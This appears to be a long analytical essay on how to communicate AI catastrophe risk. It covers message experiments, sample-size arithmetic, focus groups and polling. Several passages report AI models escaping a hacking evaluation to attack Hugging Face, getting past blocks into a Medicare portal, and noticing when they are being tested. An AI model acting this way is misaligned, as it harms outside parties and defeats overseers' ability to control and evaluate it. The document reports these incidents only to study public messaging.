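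People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found larger changes in people who knew less about the issue, so newcomers may be the easiest to persuade.

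Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. This is weak evidence against fatalism, since people who had given up would have less reason to call the risk a priority. But the survey had no question about whether anyone could reduce the risk.

The survey shows that the audience's answers changed during the evening, but not how much of the change came from the argument, from a wish to agree with the speaker, or from answering the same question twice. The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, its average estimate was about three times the average that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would be unimpeded. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the paper. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, the social pressure and the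 limits of a single event. A comparison group at another talk, or one that answered both surveys before hearing this talk, would have helped a lot.

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, tested four short texts on 100 people, 20 of them friends and family. After about three minutes, 79% said the reading had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that it is easy to influence people's views of AI risk. But nobody read an unrelated text for comparison, and the survey asked people directly whether the reading had changed their minds. The answer options were also unbalanced, with three degrees of "more concerned" and only one "less concerned". A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences among the four texts could easily have been chance.

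Campaigns often rely on focus groups instead. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers sessions in July and August 2026 with four groups: conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants registered their reactions to messages about AI risk as they heard them. The firm reports finding an argument for safety guardrails that works with all four groups. Dial tests are good for finding sentences that annoy or confuse people, which a campaign should fix before paying for an experiment. They can't show what the same people would have thought if they had heard a different message or none.

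### What the tests leave out

None of these AI studies shows whether a text made people fatalistic, whether they did anything because of it, or whether the effect lasted for weeks. Roniger's question about whether regulation would be effective comes closest to measuring fatalism, but a person can think a regulator would work and still be certain that governments will never create one.

In its survey experiments, the FrameWorks Institute asked people how far they agreed that society, the government or corporations could realistically reduce bias in AI. Some of the texts they had read criticised companies without naming a particular remedy, while others added a hopeful account of collective decisions and regulation. This is quite close to a test of messages of doom against messages about solutions. But the Institute's published graphs cover beliefs about bias and about AI's need for humans,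 and don't include results for the efficacy questions.

Even fewer of these studies measure real action, and attitudes are a poor substitute for it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults about causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. Signing was 12.8 percentage points more common than in a control group that had chatted about a neutral subject in one experiment, and 19.7 points more common in another.

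The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05), but with so few versions the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The same caution applies to every null result in this field, including Roniger's.

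### How many readers a test needs

A researcher who wants to compare two texts has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting and how often the test should detect it. The usual choice is 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real difference of that size 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people needed in each group is then

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

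The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For *d* = 0.10, *n* is about 1,570 in each group. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people. A *d* of 0.10 is small, but it could be worth having in a national campaign.

Roniger had about 300 people in each group. By the same formula, the smallest difference that groups of this size can detect with 80% power is about 0.23. If the true difference between the hopeful and fearful articles was 0.10, the experiment had only about a 23% chance of detecting it.

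A difference of 0.23 is large for two articles on the same subject. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, frightening messages with an efficacy statement outperformed those without one by 0.22. Adding a remedy to a warning about AI could plausibly have a similar effect, and Roniger's experiment could have missed it. The lack of a significant difference between fear and hope therefore does not show that they are equally good at winning support for regulation. Even if their averages had been identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from about −0.16 to 0.16.

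Showing that two texts are about equally effective requires a different test, in which the researcher decides beforehand how small a difference counts as negligible. If the limit is 0.10 and the texts really are equally effective, the test needs about 1,713 people per group to have an 80% chance of confirming that the difference is negligible.

A large total sample can also be misleading. The FrameWorks Institute's final survey wave had 3,379 participants, but they were divided among 14 texts and a control group. If the groups were equal, each had about 225 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.26.

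### Four texts for the missing test

The AI experiments so far have not varied both who is described as acting and whether the reader is given something to do in the same test. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) comes close to testing the first. In one of its experiments, the researchers varied whether a hypothetical assistant was autonomous, then measured how threatened people felt and whether they would ban advanced AI. But this changes what the AI can do, whereas a writer covering a real incident can change only which true facts to include and which to put first.

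A crossed design would vary both factors at once. The Medicare incident suits this design because accurate accounts can emphasise either the company or the AI.

| | No action offered | Action offered |
|---|---|---|
| Company as actor | "OpenAI put an experimental AI model on the live internet without its usual safeguards. It knew by August that the model had got into a government website, and told the government in September." | The same text, then: "A proposed law would require outside safety tests before such a model goes online. You can ask your representative to support it." |
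| AI as actor | "An experimental AI model ran into blocks on government websites. It kept trying, found its own way past them and opened files that were not public." | The same text, then the same two sentences about the law. |

The sentences about the law leave out the company, because a phrase like "a law that makes OpenAI test its models" would bring the company into the AI version and make the versions less distinct. The law would have to be a real proposal in the participants' own country, since the researchers will ask them to write about it. To keep the lengths equal, the texts without an action should end with two neutral sentences, perhaps about what the website is for.

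Real texts would be longer than these, and the researchers should write versions about at least three incidents. Otherwise, like Roniger, they won't be able to tell whether the emphasis or one particular article caused a result. Since each short version leaves out something important, every participant should read the full account at the end.

The two factors may also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose offering an action raises support for the law by 0.20 when the company is the actor and by 0.10 when the AI is. The interaction is the difference between those effects, 0.10. It would be especially useful to know whether the factors interact in their effect on fatalism. If the AI version makes people fatalistic only when it offers them nothing to do, writers can describe AI systems as acting as long as they include a remedy. If it makes people fatalistic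 even with a remedy, writers will have to weigh the accuracy of that description against the fatalism it causes.

An interaction takes far more people to detect than a difference between two averages, because it involves four averages, each with its own sampling error. The table shows how many people are needed for 80% power.

| Aim | People in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 0.10 between two texts | 1,570 | 3,140 |
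| Show that two equal texts differ by less than 0.10 | 1,713 | 3,426 |
| Detect an interaction of 0.20 among four texts | 785 | 3,140 |
| Detect an interaction of 0.10 among four texts | 3,140 | 12,560 |

A test with 12,560 people could also detect quite small overall effects. To find out whether naming the company matters, the researchers would compare two groups of 6,280 people, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.05. Experiments of roughly this size are feasible. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested headlines about AI risks on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain.

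A fifth group should read something unrelated. Without it, the researchers could learn which of the four texts did best but not whether all four made people more fatalistic. In the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, one comparison group read about the same issue and another wrote about something else, such as meeting a celebrity. A fifth group of 1,570 people would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.09 from any one of the four texts, and would bring the total to 14,130.

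If money allows, a third version that names both the company and the AI would be worth adding, because it describes the incident most accurately. It would require another 6,280 people, half of whom would see a message with an action and half a message without one.

### What to ask, and what to let people do

The researchers should register a few main outcomes before collecting data and treat everything else as exploratory. Three main outcomes would cover most of what a campaign needs to know.

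**Support for the law in the text** can be measured on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with as many answers for opposing the law as for supporting it.

**Fatalism.** One possible item is "Whatever people do now, AI will end up out of human control", with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A second could adapt the FrameWorks Institute's wording to "It is realistic to think that we, as a society, can keep AI under control". The survey also needs a separate question about how serious the danger is. Someone who thinks AI is harmless and someone who is very worried but believes in regulation will both reject the first statement and accept the second, though only the worried person is likely to join a campaign.

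**A letter to a legislator.** After the questions, the survey should offer participants the chance to write to their representative about the law, and the researchers should send the letters. The offer must go to everyone, including people whose text suggested no action and those who read something unrelated. Otherwise, differences in letter writing between groups would reflect who got the offer rather than the effect of the texts. Some letters will oppose the law, so people who don't know which text the writer read should judge whether each letter supports it.

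Letter writing may be the hardest outcome to change. In the climate trial described earlier, the collective-efficacy exercise raised the share of people who wrote in favour of action from about 34% to 38%. Detecting a rise of that size takes roughly 2,260 people in each of two groups. Fewer people may write about AI. If 5% write after reading a text that offers no action, a trial with 6,280 people in each group could detect a rise to a little over 6%.

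The survey should also ask who caused the incident, how responsible each party was, and how afraid and hopeful people felt, because the answers can help explain the results. If readers of the AI version blame the company as much as readers of the company version do, the two texts did not differ as the researchers intended.

Asking people about support and fatalism before they read anything would save a lot of money. If answers before and after reading have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers roughly halves the number of people needed. This doesn't work for letters, since nobody has written one beforehand. Questions asked just before the text may give away the purpose of the study, so it would be better to ask them a few days earlier, among questions on other subjects.

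The earlier answers would also show whom a text affects. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. A frightening text might win over sceptics, and an offer of action might get supporters to write, but an average over both groups could hide either result.

### The weeks afterwards

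Fear may fade in a few days, or a reader may keep thinking about a bleak article and become more fatalistic. A test that ends after ten minutes can't show which happens. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, people discussed legal kidney markets or free trade with a chatbot that used one of four kinds of argument. All four changed attitudes at first, but after seven weeks only the arguments told as stories still had an effect, so the text that works best on the day may not be the best one later.

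The researchers should repeat the questions about support and fatalism after two weeks and again after about seven. They could also ask whether people have talked to anyone about AI risk or contacted a legislator since. Those answers will be less reliable than the letters, because people misremember and like to look active.

Dropout is the main difficulty. In the climate trial, only a quarter of participants answered the two-week follow-up. At that rate, each of the four groups would shrink from 3,140 people to 785. That would still be enough to detect an overall difference of 0.10 between the company and AI versions, but the smallest detectable interaction would rise to 0.20. If the most frightened readers are the least willing to come back, the results could be biased however many people remain. Paying more for the follow-up than for the first survey would help, and the researchers should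 report how many people each group lost.

In Wilson's study, the 80 people recruited online cost $125.71, or about $1.57 each, for a survey that took around three minutes. At the same rate per minute, a ten-minute survey of 14,130 people would cost roughly $74,000, before any follow-up. A team with a tenth of that money should drop the crossed design and compare two texts, the same warning with and without a remedy. At about five dollars a person, it could afford roughly 700 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.15, and could also send the participants' letters.

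## Choosing which danger to lead with and who should deliver the warning

A leaflet or short advertisement has room for one or two dangers. Someone who mainly fears human extinction might open with job losses, assuming that readers already worry about their jobs and will keep reading. Whether that is wise depends on how people respond to each danger and whether hearing about one makes them care less about the other.

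### A ranking of eighteen messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling.

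Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In an invented example, ten people see the same four messages. A simple score for each message is the number who chose it as most compelling minus the number who chose it as least compelling, all divided by the number who saw it.

| Message about | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
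| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 6 | −0.5 |

These scores always add up to zero, so if one message scores above zero, at least one other must score below it. Suppose all ten people found the extinction message persuasive but found the other three slightly more so. All ten would choose it as the least compelling, and it would score −1, the lowest possible score, just as it would if they all thought it was ridiculous.

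In the real survey, jobs had the highest average score, weapons of mass destruction came third, and existential risk came last. Children also did well, and the three messages about them got similar scores. In contrast, one mental health message ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real") lowered the average for its theme, which would otherwise have been zero. With only three messages per theme, a theme's score partly reflects how well the team wrote them.

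The ranking is fairly solid because each message appeared about 3,500 times, alongside many different messages. But the paper's summary overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, and second-worst in some other groups. The appeal of other themes also varied by group. For example, Trump voters and the oldest respondents liked the messages about weapons, and people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality.

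The survey measured which messages people preferred, not whether any message changed their beliefs or led them to sign or write anything. Studies that did measure beliefs suggest that warnings about extinction can change them. In Roniger's study, the only one with a control group, all three articles about AI catastrophe raised support for a federal regulator. In the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, more people raised their estimates of the risk than lowered them. In Wilson's pilot study, 52% of people who read a three-minute article about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. These findings don't contradict the ranking, because a message can do poorly in a comparison of 18 and still persuade people who read it on its own.

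The theme that scored highest may also prompt less action than its score suggests. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Staff at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which are campaign and policy groups, wrote the paper. Seismic had already published research on which everyday concerns could mobilise people, and the paper presents the message test as validation of that approach. But the writers say that warnings of "mortal danger" first moved them to act on AI, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last in the test.

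### Why extinction might have come last

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people don't respond to warnings of extinction, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. Their own ranking is an imperfect test of these reasons, but it fits some better than others.

One possible explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, but two results don't fit it well. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their existing view of the world and dismiss whatever reminded them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction should then have done poorly, but they did better than messages about inequality and mental health. Messages about children also did well, even though focus group participants kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the news had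 linked to AI chatbots. A defender of the theory could reply that a child's death is different from one's own, but a biological weapon could kill the reader too.

Another reason is that people underestimate anything that keeps doubling, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster seems unrealistic to them. The survey did not test how well people understood exponential growth, so it can't show whether that understanding was related to their choices. A short message about extinction also doesn't have to mention growth. A better test would include a few growth problems to show whether the people who do worst on them also rank extinction lowest.

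The remaining reason is that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. This fits the success of the messages about jobs and children quite well. It also fits the team's Google data, in which searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and the international summit that followed, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers covered Raine's death. But people without children ranked the messages about children second, and respondents aged 65 and over, many of them presumably retired, were among the most responsive to messages about jobs. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about mental health, which is much closer to most people's daily lives. Perhaps a danger has to be familiar rather than personal. Trippenbach and colleagues say something similar about *The Day After*, whose viewers had seen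 pictures of Hiroshima.

A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will cause extinction. The survey had no question about this, but Roniger's readers found the fearful article less credible than the others. If people find the danger implausible, a campaign should look for better evidence, but if they can't bear to think about death, more evidence won't help and the campaign should change the subject.

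### From children and jobs to dangerous models

Campaigners who lead with a familiar harm but also hope to reduce a larger danger need a way to connect the two. Trippenbach and colleagues propose using the same remedies for both. A campaign about chatbots and teenage suicide could win compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Lawmakers could then apply the same rules to models that might escape their developers' control. The paper compares this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single agenda.

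The authors admit that such a campaign could also stall at age limits for chatbots, which would satisfy the public without making advanced models safer. A test for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm will not detect a model that breaks into other companies' computers, so the law would have to cover both.

Jobs ranked highest but may be a poor starting point for this strategy, because the usual remedies for job losses, retraining and income support, do nothing about a model that gets past its blocks. Someone campaigning for safety tests might therefore do better to lead with risks to children, even though that theme scored lower. A union that wants protection for its members can still lead with job losses, since that is the problem it wants to address.

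### Do extinction stories push out present harms?

Many critics worry that warnings of extinction attract too much attention. In 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess extreme risks, quotes and disputes the editorial. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) use the term "distraction hypothesis" for the underlying claim that a focus on existential threats diverts people's attention from the harms AI does now.

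They tested it in three survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some people read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

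As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. If the distraction hypothesis is right, they should also have lowered ratings of present harms. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
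| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| How much impact they would have (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

Only the May result for impact points towards distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The 95% confidence interval for June, calculated from the published figures, runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.40, which excludes a fall as large as May's but not a very small one.

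People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, which matches the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which suggests that some had not pictured what a catastrophe would involve.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. The experiments are good evidence about individual readers a few minutes after seeing headlines. An ordinary reader can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time.

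A legislature has a limited number of days for hearings, and a newspaper has only one front page. Bender and Hanna complained in 2023 that companies were steering regulators, and no survey of the public can test that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on human-like descriptions of AI, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The overview also reports Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

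Researchers could count hearings, bills and news stories about each kind of harm before and after a surge of extinction warnings, but it would still be hard to show what caused any change. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of a common version of the distraction claim, which holds that talk of extinction produces hype and investment, and that these draw attention from present harms. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, in which case the two would have risen together even if neither affected the other.

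A message about extinction probably won't make its readers indifferent to present harms. This is less reassuring for an organisation that briefs legislators, because the organisation may be competing for a single hearing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, campaigners gained a real incident to cite. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models hacked the systems surrounding the test, broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced an unusually automated cyberattack on 16 July and went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI came forward on 21 July. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited.

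PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced such escapes about a week apart, and that both companies paused some of their evaluations.

Under the questions used earlier to classify incidents, OpenAI set the goal and the models chose the means, including a target that nobody had authorised. A fair account should mention that OpenAI had asked for hacking. Otherwise readers will think that models given ordinary office work began hacking on their own. The wording of news reports varied for this incident too. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", which attributes no action to the models.

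A short version for the public might run:

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack. The models broke out of the test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, causing limited damage. Hugging Face called the police before it knew where the attack came from.

Booth also reports that observers called this the first real case of a loss of control. A leaflet that repeated "first" would later have looked wrong, because OpenAI went on to disclose that one of its models had got into the Medicare portal in June.

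### From company heads to a real case

Engagious's summer 2026 focus groups happened to compare two ways of making the larger danger believable. The messages began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. They then covered future catastrophes in which people might use AI to cause mass harm or seize control, or AI might threaten humans by itself. They ended with six policies, such as government tests for dangerous systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for crises.

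In the first round, at the end of July, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

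This fits the idea that much of the problem with extinction messages is that people don't believe them. An executive's warning relies on listeners trusting the executive, whereas an incident gives them a reason to believe the warning that doesn't depend on liking Elon Musk. The incident is also a small example of the kind of behaviour the warning is about.

The evidence is still thin, because the groups were small and the report gives neither the number of participants nor any effect sizes. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from Hugging Face. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants had rejected because they didn't think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The firm also acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounds like science fiction. Participants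 responded by bringing up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, which may have helped them grasp the danger or may have encouraged them to picture the wrong one.

Engagious also did not report testing a script that began with catastrophe and worked back to the present. Moving from present to future is a sensible guess and did well in August, but the order may not explain that result.

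In the first round, participants also supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, a result that deserves more attention than the change of script. Campaigners who only need voters to support these policies may not have to convince anyone that AI could end humanity. They would still need to if they wanted something more drastic, such as a halt to training, or if they thought people should know about the danger. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", so a message to them should describe the test or the reporting rule.

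### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

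The post passed 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, got 6.1 million views for a similar resignation post in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about one million in two days.

Senior people then joined in. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Another Anthropic safety researcher called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Within a week Altman, Amodei and Musk had all called for a slowdown.

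This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Trippenbach and colleagues, who concluded less than a year earlier that warnings of extinction don't mobilise the public. However, viewing a post on X takes no effort, and a senator's remark is not a law. Lichtenberg also thinks timing mattered more than the argument. Public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so Coxon addressed people who were already angry with the industry. On that account, present grievances prepared the audience for a warning about extinction, much as Engagious hoped its script would do in a few minutes.

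The size of the audience is not evidence of whether Coxon was right. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on availability cascades, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones. If a hundred million people have seen a warning, that is still a reason to answer it.

Coxon's post also warned of a severe threat without giving readers what the health researcher Witte calls efficacy, the sense that they can do something effective about it. Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

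A communicator who quotes an insider should separate what the insider has seen from what the insider predicts. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that models noticing when they are being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He is a good witness to that and to what his colleagues believed. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Human extinction by 2030 is a forecast, and three years of pre-training work does not make someone an authority on how governments or companies will behave before then.

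### The charge that doom sells AI

Coxon's post included the sentence "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in the *Fortune* commentary *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Few things make a technology sound more powerful than the ability to end humanity, and Serazio suggests that a product capable of that will also seem capable of handling work emails. Investors will pay more for a technology they think is immensely powerful, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

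Hubinger's post attracted the same suspicion. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that many people saw it as either a terrible gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

Other critics focus less on sales. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by *The Intercept*, Lennard (2026) sets aside what executives believe but finds it suspicious that they called for a slowdown just as people on the left and right were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with the American cigarette makers of the 1950s, who fought off regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. Kayser-Bril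 argues that AI companies fight it off by flooding public debate with possible future harms.

In the *Prospect* article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects to the deference that insiders receive. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only respond with shock. Ball thinks journalists assume that whoever builds the technology must know best, which has let the industry set the terms of the debate.

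The charge of insincerity is the easiest to answer, at least for some of the speakers. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gains nothing if the company's value rises, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Yoshua Bengio runs a nonprofit, and Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop building the most advanced systems. Norbert Wiener had no AI product to sell in 1960, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before OpenAI existed. These people may have other interests, such as book sales, donations or a reputation for foresight, but the marketing theory does not explain why they agree with the executives.

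A claim can also be true when the speaker benefits from making it. A locksmith who warns of burglars has something to sell, but there may still be burglars in the area, so it makes sense to look for evidence from other sources. Some independent evidence exists for AI. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and had nothing to gain from making OpenAI's models look powerful.

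There is little evidence either way on whether talk of doom sells AI. Lennard notes that AI shares fell during the week of the warnings, though share prices fall for many reasons. In the Georgia State University experiment, a critical article about AI reduced support for developing it further, but that article dealt with jobs, schools and similar matters. Serazio's argument is about bad news that makes the product sound more powerful, and the main audience for that news is investors. None of these experiments tested such news on investors.

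The policy someone supports when warning about AI is often more informative than guesses about their motive. An executive who says AI could kill everyone and supports a law that would delay the company's own products is hard to describe as a salesman. If the same executive proposes self-regulation instead, Kayser-Bril's account becomes more convincing. Even *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which is generally sceptical of the distraction claim, accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms. Support for regulation can also be self-interested if the rules would cost smaller rivals more.

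Most of these replies don't answer Ball's objection. An honest engineer can still be the wrong person to ask about employment law or how a regulator should work, and hearing only from engineers gives the public a narrow view of the choices. But the objection is about who gets to speak. Neither it nor Hinton's Nobel Prize shows whether he is right about the danger.

### Does the speaker matter?

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how much the messenger matters when people are told about AI's effect on the environment. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to a short text on the subject, which was either positive or negative and came from either a scientist or a journalist.

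The content had a large effect. On a scale from −100 to 100, a negative text from a scientist lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points, and one from a journalist lowered it by 30. Positive texts raised it by 20 and 21 points. Of the many outcomes tested, the source significantly affected only how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. With that many tests, one false positive would not be surprising.

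This finding may not apply to warnings of extinction. People can check a claim about electricity use against things they know, but not a forecast about superintelligence, so they may rely more on who is making the forecast. The two sources were also quite similar. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, and neither stood to make money from the reader's conclusion. The experiment suggests that it matters little which of two apparently disinterested people delivers a message, but a campaign can't use it to decide whether to quote Amodei, Coxon or Hinton. Judging by Engagious's experience with conservatives, company heads may be a bad choice for some audiences, although the executives' politics or fame may have put people off as much as their financial interest did.

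A direct test would attribute the same warning to the head of an AI company, a former employee who gave up shares, a university scientist with no stake, or nobody. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between any two versions would take about 6,280 people in total. Researchers should ask participants whether they believe the warning and whether they think the speaker gains from it, since the second answer could explain the first.

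A communicator can disclose the speaker's financial interests in the warning itself so that readers can judge them: "Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before he had earned any of its shares but still owns some in OpenAI, says that the models he worked with could tell when they were being tested." This is clumsier than "an AI insider warns", but it makes the warning harder to dismiss over the OpenAI shares because readers already know about them.

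## Public concern, powerlessness and the actions a message can offer

Most Americans were already uneasy about AI by the autumn of 2026, so few warnings need to create concern from scratch. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a September survey in which 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

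*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that had recruited people at random and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. Most of the rise in concern happened a few years ago. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in June 2026.

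Attitudes toward AI are different outside the United States. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled.

How frightened people seem depends a good deal on the question they are asked. Roser takes the Quinnipiac result to mean that 73% of Americans believe AI could threaten human survival. This slightly overstates the result, because Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI "could potentially" do so, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think improbable. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that when a poll for the magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, 27% said it was.

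Quinnipiac also asked a question very close to the choice between portraying AI as a tool and as an agent. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The majority don't necessarily dismiss the second danger, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own. Audiences will probably agree more readily at first with a message about reckless companies than with one about agents, which needs more explanation.

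### Worried, but voting on something else

People's concern about an issue is a poor guide to its salience, or how high they rank it among other issues. Polls on salience look contradictory because they let people choose from different numbers of issues.

| Who answered, and when in 2026 | What they chose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, October (AP-NORC) | Every issue that was among the most important for their vote | 35% |
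| Registered voters, May–June (*The Argument*) | Their own top two issues | 6% |
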